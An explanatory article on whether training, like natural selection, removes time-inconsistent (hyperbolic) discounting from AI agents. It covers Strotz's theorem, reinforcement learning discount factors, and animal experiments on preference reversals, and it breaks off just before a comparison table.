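# Does training select against time-inconsistent discounting in AI agents?

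## What is time-inconsistent discounting, and how could a trained agent have it?

Time-inconsistent discounting is a way of valuing future rewards in which an agent's ranking of two rewards reverses merely because time passes. Someone who decides in January to save all of a June bonus, but then spends it in June although nothing unexpected has happened, may be discounting this way. Economists have analysed the pattern since the 1950s. It matters for AI because developers train agents to choose among rewards that arrive at different times, and an agent that drops its plans halfway is hard to predict.

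It is unclear whether training removes time-inconsistent preferences from an AI agent, leaves them alone or creates them. People often argue that evolution removes them from animals, because an animal that keeps abandoning its plans loses out to one that carries them through. Training resembles evolution in that both keep whatever scores better, but they differ in what they score and over what span of time. Hyperbolic discounting, the best-known inconsistent pattern, can also be derived as the right response to an unknown risk of losing the reward.

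### Discount functions

A discount function determines the weight an agent gives a reward based on when the reward arrives. The agent values a future reward at its size times this weight, and a plan at the sum of its weighted rewards.

Under exponential discounting, each extra day of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor, γ (gamma), so a reward t days away has weight γ^t. With γ = 0.9, each extra day removes a tenth of the remaining weight, whether that day is tomorrow or next year. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this form in 1937. He called the assumption behind it arbitrary, according to the review *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002). Economists adopted it anyway, largely because it was simple.

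Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight of a reward at delay t is 1/(1+kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. With k = 1 and time in days, the weights run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first day of delay halves the reward's weight, while the tenth reduces the remaining weight by only one eleventh. People's answers to survey questions often roughly follow this kind of curve. In a 1981 study that Frederick and colleagues describe, Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need in a month, a year or ten years to match $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent.

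Economists often replace the hyperbola with a simpler quasi-hyperbolic form. A reward available now has weight 1, and a reward t periods away has weight βδ^t, where β and δ are constants between 0 and 1. β reduces the value of all delayed rewards by the same proportion, and δ works exactly like γ. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the form in 1968 to study altruism between generations, and David Laibson later applied it to household saving. Some data support it. When Frederick and colleagues pooled estimates from many studies and excluded those with horizons of a year or less, they found no evidence that discount rates kept falling as horizons lengthened, which fits the quasi-hyperbolic form better than a smooth hyperbola.

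### Sixteen on Tuesday or thirty on Wednesday

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give an example simple enough to work by hand (AGI is artificial general intelligence). On Monday, an agent learns that on Tuesday it will choose between receiving 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. It discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so it weights a payoff t days away by 1/(1+t).

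On Monday, the 16 is one day away and worth 16 × 1/2 = 8, while the 30 is two days away and worth 30 × 1/3 = 10, so the agent prefers to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 is immediate and worth 16, while the 30 is one day away and worth 30 × 1/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16. The amounts and dates have not changed, and the agent has learned nothing new. This is a preference reversal, in which the agent chooses the larger, later reward in advance but the smaller, sooner one when it is available immediately.

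Whether the agent changes its mind depends on the amounts. The weight of Wednesday relative to Tuesday falls from 2/3 on Monday to 1/2 on Tuesday, so the agent's preference reverses only if the smaller reward is between one half and two thirds of the larger. If the Wednesday payment is 30, any Tuesday payment between 15 and 20 produces a reversal. The agent prefers to wait on both days if the Tuesday payment is 12, and prefers the Tuesday payment on both days if it is 22. An experimenter who tests only amounts outside this range will find no reversal, even in an agent whose weights are fully hyperbolic.

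Exponential weights never produce a reversal, whatever the amounts. On Monday the agent compares 16γ with 30γ², and on Tuesday it compares 16 with 30γ. Dividing both sides of Monday's comparison by γ gives Tuesday's, so the agent makes the same choice on both days. With γ = 0.9 it waits both times (14.4 against 24.3, then 16 against 27). With γ = 0.5 it is very impatient but still consistent, because it takes the 16 both times (8 against 7.5, then 16 against 15).

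The hyperbolic agent's ranking of its options on Monday conflicts with its ranking on Tuesday, but each day's ranking is complete and transitive, and the agent acts on it that day. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that economists ordinarily require nothing more of a rational agent.

### Strotz's theorem, and weights fixed by date

The general result comes from an older paper, Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz considered a person who chooses the best consumption plan for the years ahead and can revise it later, with income and tastes turning out as expected. He proved that when the weight on a future date depends only on its distance from the present, the person will keep to the original plan at every later moment if and only if the discount function is exponential. With any other function of delay, the person will in some situations abandon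 the plan that was best at the start.

Suppose delays are counted in whole days. Today the agent gives tomorrow and the days after it the weights D(1), D(2), D(3) and so on. Tomorrow it will give those same days the weights D(0), D(1), D(2) and so on. Its ranking of plans is sure to stay the same only if the new weights are the old ones multiplied by a single positive number, which leaves every comparison unchanged. This requires D(1)/D(0) = D(2)/D(1) = D(3)/D(2), and so on. Each day of delay must therefore multiply the weight by the same factor, which is the definition of exponential discounting.

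Discounting can be time-inconsistent only if the weights depend on delay. Strotz illustrated this with a glass of champagne on 26 September. He might give it extra weight because the day is near. That weight is delay-based, since it depends on the distance from the present, and it changes as the day approaches. He might instead give the champagne extra weight because the day is his birthday. That weight is date-based, which means the agent fixes it at the start and it stays the same as time passes.

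Discount weights tied to fixed dates are time-consistent, whatever their shape. If the agent in the example permanently assigns the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3 to Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, then on Tuesday it still values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10. It therefore waits for the 30 and its preference doesn't reverse, even though the discount curve is the same hyperbola as before.

| Weights | Monday's values of 16 and 30 | Tuesday's values of 16 and 30 | Choice |
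|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 14.4 and 24.3 | 16 and 27 | waits on both days |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 8 and 7.5 | 16 and 15 | takes 16 on both days |
| Hyperbolic, delay-based | 8 and 10 | 16 and 15 | reverses |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | 7.2 and 12.15 | 16 and 13.5 | reverses |
| Hyperbolic, date-based from Monday | 8 and 10 | 8 and 10 | waits on both days |

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) extends Strotz's theorem to the kind of agent that computer scientists build, which acts in discrete steps in an environment that may be random. The agent can have a different list of weights at each step, and it is time-consistent in all environments if and only if each later list is proportional to the first over the dates that remain. Strotz's result follows when the weights depend on delay, and the consistency of date-based weights follows when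 the list never changes. An agent with inconsistent weights may still act consistently in an environment that never offers it a choice like the one between the 16 and the 30. The paper also shows that if the weights drift only slightly from proportionality, as they might through rounding errors, the agent's later changes of plan leave it only slightly worse off by its original standard.

### Diminishing impatience is a different thing

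Most evidence for hyperbolic discounting comes from questions that people answer in a single sitting. Someone says that she would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days. She minds a day's delay less the further off it is, which is called diminishing impatience. Both answers describe her preferences now, so a researcher has to ask again in 30 days to learn whether she will change her mind. Frederick and colleagues noted that the studies they reviewed had shown the pattern only within a single sitting, with an implicit belief that the reversal over time would follow.

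An agent can have diminishing impatience without being time-inconsistent, as the agent with date-based hyperbolic weights shows. On Monday, it prefers 16 now to 30 tomorrow, because their discounted values are 16 and 15. Also on Monday, it prefers 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday, because their discounted values are 10 and 8. This is diminishing impatience, yet on Tuesday the agent still waits for the 30. An agent can also be time-inconsistent without having diminishing impatience on any given day. For example, an agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 on Monday and γ = 0.5 on Tuesday plans on Monday to wait for the 30, then takes the 16 on Tuesday.

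*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) distinguishes three properties of preferences. Preferences are stationary if, at any one moment, the agent's ranking of two dated payments depends only on the amounts and the time between the dates. They are time-invariant if the agent ranks payments the same way every day, with dates counted from that day. They are time-consistent if the agent's ranking of payments on fixed dates stays the same from day to day. Any two of these properties imply the third. We can therefore infer a later preference reversal from diminishing impatience only if we also assume time invariance. Discount weights based on delay are time-invariant by construction, but weights based on date generally are not.

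Halevy then tested the premise on first-year economics students in Canada. They chose between a payment of $10 or $100 and a payment one week later, first when the sooner payment was immediate and then when it was several weeks away. After those weeks had passed, the students faced the choice again. More than half were time-consistent, but only three quarters of the consistent students had stationary preferences, as did about half of the inconsistent ones. A single questionnaire would therefore have classified many consistent students as inconsistent and many inconsistent students as consistent, and nothing suggests that it would be more reliable for an AI agent.

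### Naive and sophisticated agents

An agent whose preferences will reverse may or may not foresee it. A naive agent expects its later self to keep to the plan. On Monday it counts on receiving 30, does nothing to protect that outcome, and takes the 16 on Tuesday. A sophisticated agent knows on Monday that it will take the 16, so it values the open choice at only 8. It would give up that choice for any guaranteed Wednesday payment above 24, since on Monday it values 24 on Wednesday at 24/3, or 8. It would therefore sacrifice almost 6 of the 30 to bind its later self. Strotz called this the strategy of precommitment. He thought an agent that cannot precommit will choose the best plan among those it will actually carry out, which he called consistent planning.

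In the basic example, both agents end up with the 16, so their choice on Tuesday does not tell them apart. They differ in whether they will give something up on Monday for a commitment.

Naivety can be far worse for an agent than losing 14 units of reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a single reward at any step, where the reward grows a little with every step of waiting and never reaches 1. The agent gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and none to anything later. At each step it sees that the reward will be larger at the next step and plans to collect it then, so it waits forever and receives nothing. An exponential discounter in the same environment eventually collects the reward. Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead weight rewards in much the same way as the agent that waits forever, but Lattimore and Hutter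 remark that these programs seem rarely to suffer for it, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

### How training shapes an agent's choices

So far, we have assumed that each agent has a discount function. A trained agent has whatever its training produced, and to describe what that might be, we need a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards.

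A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In current systems it is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. In the running example, the policy takes the day and the offer as inputs and outputs a probability of waiting. Some policies can use everything that has happened so far, while a memoryless policy uses only the current observation, with no clock or record of the past.

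An episode is one complete run of the task, such as the three days from Monday to Wednesday. Training normally consists of many episodes, and the agent starts each one afresh.

The agent is trained to increase its return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, weighted or unweighted. If the rewards are unweighted, the return is 30 when the agent waits and 16 when it does not.

In most reinforcement learning, the weights are exponential and the developer picks γ. Economists use γ to describe how willing a person is to trade present for future consumption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts this with the practice of computer scientists, who often treat γ as a tuning parameter. A value below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, and it makes the standard learning procedures converge. Values very close to 1 can make learning slow and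 unstable. So a developer may set γ to 0.99 without wanting an impatient agent.

Gradient-based training runs some episodes, estimates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the expected return, moves all the parameters a small step in the better direction, and repeats. If the policy waits with probability p, its expected unweighted return is 16(1 − p) + 30p, or 16 + 14p. This rises with p, so each training step makes waiting a little more likely. Training acts on what the policy does in the episodes it encounters and has no direct access to anything one might call the agent's preferences.

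### Three places where the inconsistency may sit

The claim that a trained system discounts inconsistently can refer to its training objective, the behaviour of the trained policy, or the preferences the model states when asked.

The training objective is the formula for the return. With exponential weights, it is time-consistent by Strotz's theorem. With hyperbolic weights, its consistency depends on when the count of time begins. If the weights count from the start of the episode, they are date-based and the objective is consistent, although a policy may need to know how much time has passed in order to do well. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) argue in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that an influential 2019 attempt by William Fedus and colleagues to bring hyperbolic discounting into reinforcement learning overlooked this need. If the weights restart at each decision, they are delay-based and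 give the agent a different objective at every step.

A trained policy need not contain anything like a plan, so an experimenter has to make two offers to find a reversal. In one episode the agent makes a binding choice on Monday, and in another it chooses on Tuesday. A policy that locks in the 30 on Monday but takes the 16 on Tuesday has reversed. If training included only the Tuesday offer, it didn't reward any particular answer to the Monday offer, and the policy's answer to that offer is a by-product of whatever else the network learned.

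Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can state preferences. Developers first train them to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people, and commonly train them further with rewards. If a model is asked whether it would rather have $100 today or $110 tomorrow, its answer may reflect how people write about money and waiting, and may have little to do with how the model acts during a long task. Miller and Yampolskiy list human preferences as one possible source of inconsistency in an advanced AI, along with accident and deliberate design.

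The training objective, the policy's behaviour and the model's stated preferences can differ in how they discount the future. A developer may train a model on a consistent objective and still end up with a policy that reverses its choices on offers outside its training, or with a model that describes itself as impatient and then waits. Strotz's theorem establishes which objectives are consistent, but not whether gradient-based training on a consistent objective also pushes the policy's behaviour and the model's stated preferences towards consistency.

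## Did evolution remove time-inconsistent preferences from animals?

Evolution has not completely removed time-inconsistent preferences from animals. In laboratory experiments, many pigeons choose a larger, later portion of food and then switch to a smaller, sooner one when they get the chance. Rats seem to weight future rewards in a way that could produce the same switch. There is still a serious argument that natural selection should eliminate such behaviour, but it applies only where its premises are true.

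### The argument and its premises

Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants over their whole lives. If an animal starts on the plan that would give it the most descendants, then abandons it halfway although nothing unexpected has happened, it will leave fewer descendants than a rival that completes the plan. If offspring inherit their parents' way of choosing, consistent animals will make up a growing share of each generation until few inconsistent ones remain.

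The argument that evolution removed time-inconsistent preferences assumes heritable variation, because selection cannot spread a consistent way of choosing that no animal has. The choice must also recur over many generations, since selection cannot act on a situation that no ancestor met. Reversing a preference must reduce an animal's number of descendants enough to matter beside everything else that affects survival. There must also be no simpler rule that does as well overall. Keeping track of dates and amounts takes brain tissue and energy, so a crude rule that gets nearly as much food may leave an animal better off.

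The argument also depends on the assumption that the plan was right and the change of mind was wrong. Suppose the 16 on Tuesday and the 30 on Wednesday are units of food. If a day's delay reduces the food's contribution to the animal's descendants by a tenth, the 30 is worth 27 on Tuesday, and an animal that takes the 16 loses 11. If a day's delay halves the contribution, the 30 is worth only 15, so the animal should take the 16. Any preference for waiting that it had on Monday was then a mistake, which the reversal corrects. If the animal cannot commit itself on Monday, its Monday preference does not affect its behavior, so selection cannot act on that preference.

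### The discount rate that selection favours

Which plan is best depends on how much a later birth counts compared with an earlier one. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) works this out for a simple asexual species. Every newborn reaches age one, a fraction survive to age two, and the survivors then die.

Suppose half of one-year-olds survive to age two, and animals have an average of 1.5 offspring at age one and 2 at age two. If there were 50 one-year-olds last year and there are 100 this year, the 100 have 150 offspring and the 25 survivors from last year have 50. That makes 200 one-year-olds next year, so the population doubles annually.

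Now suppose a mutant has only 1 offspring at age one but more at age two. A birth at age two counts for only a quarter as much as a birth at age one, because half the mutants die before they can have the later births and the rest of the population doubles in the meantime. To make up for the half a birth it gave up at age one, the mutant therefore needs 2 extra births at age two, for a total of 4. If it has only 3, mutants multiply by 1.82 a year while the others multiply by 2, and after ten years the ratio of mutants to others falls to about 40 percent of its starting value. If it has 5, mutants multiply by 2.16 a year and take over the population.

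In general, delaying a birth by a year multiplies its weight by the probability of surviving that year, divided by the factor by which the population grows. This is equivalent to discounting at the population growth rate plus the mortality rate. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2009) derives the same result for animals that reproduce at many ages, provided that individuals' risks of death are independent. When mortality is the same at every age, each year of delay changes the weight of a birth by the same proportion, so the discounting is exponential and the animal never has a reason to change its mind. This is the best formal support for the view that selection produces time-consistent preferences.

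The formula gives rates that look too low for people. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that hunter-gatherers' annual mortality was 1 percent at age ten and 4 percent at age sixty, while the human population hardly grew over two million years. Studies of people today have found discount rates as high as 12 to 20 percent a year.

Rogers made an earlier attempt to derive a human discount rate, based on kinship, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994). He assumed that human time preferences are in evolutionary equilibrium, so that no mutation changing them could spread. He considered a mother who saves something for her daughter to use when the daughter reaches the mother's present age. The savings will be as useful to the daughter then as they are to the mother now, but the daughter carries only half of her mother's genes, so the benefit counts half as much toward spreading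 those genes. Halving the weight once per generation gives a discount rate of about 2 percent a year. Rogers also concluded that young adults should discount faster than their elders.

In a comment with the same title as Rogers's paper, *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, Robson and Szentes (2008) accepted Rogers's approach but rejected the resulting number. A mother of 20 saving for her newborn has to wait 20 years for the daughter to reach her age, and halving over 20 years is about 3.5 percent a year. For a mother of 30, the same reasoning gives 2.3 percent. No single interest rate can suit both, so most such mothers would save either nothing or as much as they could, and the calculation fails. In one of Robson and Szentes's examples, a mother did best by saving nothing for her daughter to receive at the same age. They also objected that Rogers had ignored the chance that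 a daughter dies before she receives anything, and had counted all offspring as equally valuable although those who inherit more are more likely to survive. In a later paper, Robson and colleagues found that sexual reproduction may well make parents more patient. The dispute is about how steeply people should discount, and neither side's argument gives anyone a reason to reverse a choice.

### When everyone faces the same risk

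Robson and Samuelson attribute the high discount rates to shared risks. A hard winter or an epidemic kills many animals at once, which slows a population's growth even if the average death rate stays the same.

Suppose every animal has two offspring and dies, and half the offspring survive on average. If deaths are independent, the population holds steady. If instead 90 percent survive in good years and 10 percent in bad ones, the population multiplies by 1.8 in a good year and by 0.2 in a bad one. One year of each leaves 36 percent of the original number, equivalent to a decline of 40 percent each year.

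If the shocks affect all ages equally, they slow growth without changing the trade-off between earlier and later births. Selection then favours the discount rate that would suit a population facing only average conditions, which is higher than the sum of the actual growth and mortality rates. Rare disasters may therefore explain why people discount faster than the simple formula predicts.

Shocks that affect some ages more than others can make discounting non-exponential. The discount rate falls as an animal gets older under conditions that Robson and Samuelson consider plausible, including small shocks that are equally variable and equally correlated across ages. It rises with age in a variant where the shocks affect newborns differently depending on their parents' age. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* presents another model, which suggests that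 discount rates are likely to be U-shaped over a lifetime.

A discount rate that varies with age does not cause preference reversals. The trade-off between having offspring at age nine and at age ten depends on conditions at those ages, so it is the same whether the animal is one, five or nine. The weights on offspring are therefore date-based, with the animal's own birth as the start of the episode. Some animals do change their minds, and something other than age differences in births and deaths must explain why.

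### Fruit that may ripen early

*Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) proposes that uncertainty about when rewards arrive causes time-inconsistent preferences. Its example is a blackbird that can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The blackberries contain more calories but usually ripen later. Either fruit may ripen early, and a flock of crows may arrive at any moment and eat all of it.

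The numbers in this example are invented. The raspberries are worth 16 and ripen by day 5, while the blackberries are worth 20 and ripen by day 10. On each earlier day, 8 percent of all bushes of each kind ripen, so 40 percent of raspberry bushes ripen before day 5 and 80 percent of blackberry bushes ripen before day 10. The rest ripen on the final day. The hazard rate from the crows is a constant 0.1 per day. The table shows what watching each bush is worth to a bird that has seen neither ripe fruit nor crows so far.

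| Day | Raspberries | Blackberries | Better bush to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9 | 11.6 | blackberries |
| 2 | 12.4 | 12.6 | blackberries |
| 3 | 13.4 | 13.2 | raspberries |
| 4 | 14.6 | 13.8 | raspberries |

The blackberries are appealing at first largely because they might ripen well before day 10. Each day without ripe fruit makes that less likely. The raspberries also become less likely to ripen early, but this matters less because they are worth less and are due soon anyway.

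Dasgupta and Maskin prove that the switch can only go in this direction. As time passes, each fruit's usual ripening date comes nearer, which raises its value in proportion to its current value. When the two bushes are equally good, this gain is the same for both. But the remaining chance of early ripening also shrinks, and that loss is proportional to the size of the reward, so it is larger for the blackberries. From then on, the raspberries are the better choice. The same holds for many other patterns of ripening, but not all. For example, if only the raspberries could ripen early during some period, waiting through it without getting any fruit would lower the value of the raspberries but not of the blackberries.

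The blackbird's switch is not time-inconsistent, because the bird is responding to having learned that the fruit did not ripen early. On day 0, its best plan is to watch the blackberries and move to the raspberries between day 2 and day 3 if nothing has ripened. It would gain nothing by preventing itself from moving.

Inconsistency arises because animals act on instinct. Dasgupta and Maskin assume an animal can judge how large a reward is and when it will probably arrive, but not how likely it is to come early. Its urges therefore suit the average situation its ancestors faced. If an experimenter delivers food at fixed times, the animal learns nothing from an hour without food, but it still feels the urge to switch and abandons the larger reward even when waiting would be best.

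Even with fixed dates, the blackbird would be wrong to hold out while the crows were still a threat, because 16 on day 5 would be worth 9.7 on day 0, and 20 on day 10 would be worth only 7.4. The bird's mistake would be choosing the blackberries in the first place. Holding out becomes the better plan if the threat of losing the food disappears too, as it does in a cage.

Robson and Samuelson have two objections to this model. It assumes that evolution maximises total food, discounted only for the risk of loss, whereas their own analysis implies that animals should discount later rewards even without such risk. It also builds the hazards of the ancestral environment into the animal's preferences, and they would first want to know whether behaviour can be explained without that assumption.

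### Pigeons that learn to bind themselves

Dasgupta and Maskin compared their model with pigeon experiments that Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green began in 1972 and George Ainslie continued in 1974. Put simply, a pigeon pecked one of two keys to choose between a smaller, sooner portion of food and a larger, later one. It could switch some time later, before either portion arrived. A third key, available only at the start, removed the chance to switch. Each pigeon went through this many times.

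Most pigeons soon settled on one portion as their initial choice in most rounds, some on the larger and others on the smaller. Many of those that initially chose the larger portion later switched to the smaller one, which is a preference reversal in the full sense, but few of those that initially chose the smaller portion switched to the larger.

Pigeons rarely used the third key in the early rounds. Most of those that came to use it regularly had often switched from the larger portion to the smaller one. A large fraction of all the frequent switchers ended up choosing the larger portion and pecking the third key to hold themselves to it.

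Dasgupta and Maskin explain this by adding a simple form of learning to their model. An animal repeats behaviour that has brought more food, unless a strong urge prevents it. A pigeon cannot easily resist the urge to switch when the smaller portion is close, but it has no such urge at the start of a round, so it can learn to peck the third key then. It needs many rounds to learn that switching brings less food here, so it rarely pecks the key early on. By the end, the pigeon acts like a sophisticated agent, but it can learn to do so by trial and error, without foresight.

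The model fits the pattern well, but Dasgupta and Maskin already knew these findings when they built it. A stronger test would measure how often food arrives early in the wild for several species and check whether the model correctly predicts which ones reverse their preferences. Dasgupta and Maskin called for this kind of research themselves. They were also puzzled that animals seem to have no mechanism for turning off the urge once experience has shown it to be harmful. They suggested that maintaining such a mechanism may take too much of the body's resources when learning to commit oneself in advance works nearly as well.

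### Rats in two tasks

A laboratory choice between two portions of food may be too artificial to show how animals value time. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019) therefore compared such choices with a task modelled on foraging. The rats, in two groups of eight, pressed levers for sugar water.

In the foraging task, a lever represented a patch of food that ran out as the rat pressed it, with each press typically giving 8 microlitres less sugar water than the one before. A rat could leave at any time by poking its nose into a port, and after a delay representing travel it could start on a fresh patch. To collect the most sugar water over time, a rat should leave once its patch yields less per second than the average for the whole environment, including travel time. Ecologists call this rule the marginal value theorem.

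In one experiment, patches started at 60, 90 or 120 microlitres, and travel between patches took 10 or 30 seconds. The rats correctly stayed longer in richer patches, and about 1.9 presses longer when travel took 30 seconds, but on average they stayed about 3.4 presses too long. A rat that stays too long takes small immediate rewards instead of travelling to larger ones, which might reflect discounting.

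To check this, Kane and colleagues moved a delay without changing its effect on the rate of reward. Every harvest took 15 seconds. In one condition the sugar water came at once, and in the other it came after 3 seconds, with a shorter pause afterwards. The rats left about 2.3 presses earlier when they had to wait for the sugar water. A rat that cared only about its long-run intake would have behaved the same way in both conditions.

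The second group of rats did a different foraging experiment and then a standard choice task. In the choice task, one lever gave 40 microlitres after 1 second, and the other gave 40, 80 or 120 microlitres after 1, 2, 4 or 6 seconds. In each episode, the rats made ten forced presses to learn what the levers offered, and then ten free choices. Longer delays made the rats less willing to choose the larger reward, even when the experimenters shortened the pause afterwards so that waiting did not reduce the rats' intake per minute. The effect was weaker in that condition, so the rats also took some account of the time after a reward.

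Kane and colleagues then fitted several discount functions to the data, and a quasi-hyperbolic function fitted best in both tasks. Their version, a weighted average of a steep exponential and a shallow one, differs from the economists' βδ^t but also falls quickly at first and slowly later. For three of the eight rats, the function fitted to foraging predicted choices in the standard task better than the function fitted to those choices did. For all eight, the function fitted to the standard task predicted foraging worse than the function fitted to foraging did.

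The study did not observe a reversal, because the experimenters never offered a rat the same two rewards both in advance and when they were close. Inferring a reversal from the shape of the curve requires assuming that the weight a rat gives a reward depends on its delay from the moment of choice. That assumption is easier to make here than with a single questionnaire, because each rat made between 590 and 2,810 free choices per condition over many sessions, and the fitted functions measured delay from each choice.

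### Short-sighted rules that pay

Animals' impatience in the laboratory may come from a simple rule that works well in the wild. The proposed rule is to choose whatever gives the most food per second of waiting, counting only the time until the next food arrives. *Optimal Short-Sighted Rules* (Bourgeois-Gironde, 2012) discusses an experiment in which David Stephens and D. Anderson tested this idea on blue jays.

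Suppose a bird can choose between a small reward of 2 pellets after 5 seconds and a large reward of 4 pellets after 15 seconds, with 30 seconds between trials. Under the rule, the bird compares 2/5 (0.4) with 4/15 (0.27) pellets per second and takes the small reward. Counting the interval between trials, the small reward yields 2/35 (0.057) pellets per second and the large one 4/45 (0.089). By following the rule, the bird misses more than a third of the food it could have had.

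In a patch, the bird has already eaten the first 2 pellets when it has to choose. It can stay 10 seconds for 2 more, or leave, travel for 30 seconds and get 2 pellets 5 seconds after arriving. Under the rule, the bird compares 2/10 with 2/35 and stays, which also gives the best long-run intake. The rule gives the best long-run choice whatever the numbers. If the rewards are G₁ after t₁ and G₂ after t₂, and travel takes T, the bird stays when (G₂ − G₁)/(t₂ − t₁) is greater than G₁/(T + t₁). Multiplying out shows that this is true exactly when G₂/(T + t₂), the long-run rate from staying, is greater than G₁/(T + t₁), the long-run rate from leaving. The bird does not have to look far ahead, because travel is part of the wait for its next food.

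Stephens and Anderson gave the jays both the direct choice and the patch task, with the same amounts and times, and varied the interval between trials or patches. When the small reward came after 5 seconds, longer intervals made the jays more likely to choose the large reward in the patch task, as the rule predicts. In the direct choice, longer intervals made them less likely to choose the large reward, whereas the rule predicts no effect. When the small reward came after 50 seconds, the interval had no effect in either task. So the rule explains why the same bird can look patient in one setting and impatient in another, but it does not explain all of the jays' behaviour.

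The rats are harder to explain this way. They were short-sighted in patches too, staying too long, even though the rule should have worked well there. They also responded to delays after the reward, which a rule based only on the time until the next food would ignore in a direct choice. A good foraging rule may explain some animal impatience, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Common choices and rare ones

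Selection may also leave reversals in place because avoiding them would reduce an animal's fitness overall. Adriani and Sonderegger (2014), in *Evolution of similarity judgements in intertemporal choice*, assume that telling two dates apart requires a larger brain, which reduces fitness by a fixed amount. They show that selection then favours animals that distinguish today from tomorrow but treat a year from now and a year and a day from now as the same.

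Suppose a day's delay halves the value of food, so that 30 units tomorrow are worth 15 today, and 16 today is the better choice. An animal that confuses the two dates takes the 30 and loses 1 unit. If both rewards are ten days further off, the same confusion loses it only about a thousandth of a unit, because the extra delay halves the loss ten times. If telling the dates apart takes effort worth a tenth of a unit, the effort is worthwhile for the near choice but not for the distant one. The animal therefore prefers the 30 when both rewards are distant and the 16 when they are near, and it corrects its earlier mistake by switching. On this account, an animal that committed itself in advance would do worse, which is the opposite of what Dasgupta and Maskin concluded about the pigeons.

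*Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* (Netzer, 2009) reaches a related conclusion without assuming that animals confuse dates. In Netzer's model, selection makes an animal's feelings most sensitive to differences between outcomes where choices are frequent and mistakes are harmful. He proposes that this explains conflicts between short-run and long-run interests.

Selection may also have trouble reaching distant rewards. Villmoare, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting*, simulated a population of 500 agents that could evolve towards a near reward or a more distant one. The population moved to the distant reward only if it was much larger and not too far off, and hardly ever if it was uncertain. The simulation partly builds in this result, because distance represents both time and how far the population must evolve through less successful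 forms, which is difficult even when time plays no part. The simulation also concerns impatience rather than preference reversals.

These models differ on which of two conflicting preferences is the mistake, but in all of them the strength of selection depends on how much a mistake reduces an animal's number of descendants. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model and in Netzer's, it also depends on how often the choice arises. We can therefore expect selection to remove a reversal that regularly leaves an animal with fewer descendants in a choice its ancestors often faced. Selection has little effect on reversals in rare choices, and pigeons' ancestors never encountered keys that delivered grain on a fixed schedule. To predict from evolution whether a particular agent will be consistent, we need to know which choices shaped it and how much reversals harmed it in those choices.

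## Is hyperbolic discounting under an unknown hazard really inconsistent?

Hyperbolic discounting under an unknown hazard is consistent if the agent remembers how long it has survived. An agent that doesn't know its risk of losing a reward has good reason to weight future rewards hyperbolically and to revise those weights as time passes without a loss. The revised weights preserve its original ranking of any two rewards. An unknown hazard therefore justifies diminishing impatience but doesn't explain preference reversals.

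### How an unknown hazard produces a hyperbola

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, started from the idea that a future reward is worth less if the agent might die or the reward might disappear before the agent collects it. His agent cares only about how much it receives on average, not about the wait itself, so it values a reward at its size times the probability of collecting it.

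Suppose first that the hazard rate is a known constant, λ. The probability of survival then shrinks at a rate of λ times its current value, so the probability of surviving until time t is e^(−λt). This equals γ^t with γ = e^(−λ). A hazard rate of 0.105 per day gives a γ of about 0.9, and a rate of 1 per day gives a γ of about 0.37. An agent that knows its hazard rate should therefore discount exponentially.

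Now suppose the hazard rate is constant but the agent does not know its value. For each possible rate, the probability of survival is still e^(−λt). The agent's overall probability of survival is the average of these curves, weighted by how likely it thinks each rate is. Sozou showed that the average is exactly hyperbolic if the hazard prior is itself exponential, which means that low rates are the most likely and higher ones steadily less so. If the prior has mean k, its density at λ is (1/k)e^(−λ/k), and the average takes three steps:

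1. Multiply the density of each rate by the probability of surviving at that rate. This gives (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt), or (1/k)e^(−λ(1/k + t)).
2. Add up the results for all rates from zero upwards. The integral of e^(−λa) over that range is 1/a, so the total is (1/k)/(1/k + t).
3. Multiply the top and bottom by k. The result is 1/(1 + kt).

The constant k, which sets how steeply the hyperbola falls, is thus the hazard rate the agent expects at the start.

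The averaged curve flattens because agents that face high hazards die first. Suppose 100 agents face a 50 percent chance of dying each day and another 100 face a 10 percent chance. After one day, 50 of the first group and 90 of the second remain. After two days, 25 and 81 remain. The overall daily death rate falls from 30 percent on the first day to 24 percent on the second and 19 percent on the third, although no individual's risk has changed. Low-risk agents make up half the population at the start and 85 percent of the survivors after three days. An agent that does not know which group it belongs to should expect its estimate of its own risk to fall in the same way if it survives.

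A different prior over the hazard rate gives a different discount curve. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) work out the case where all hazard rates from zero to some limit c are equally likely. A reward at delay t then has weight (1 − e^(−ct))/(ct). The next table compares three agents that all expect an average hazard rate of 1 per day.

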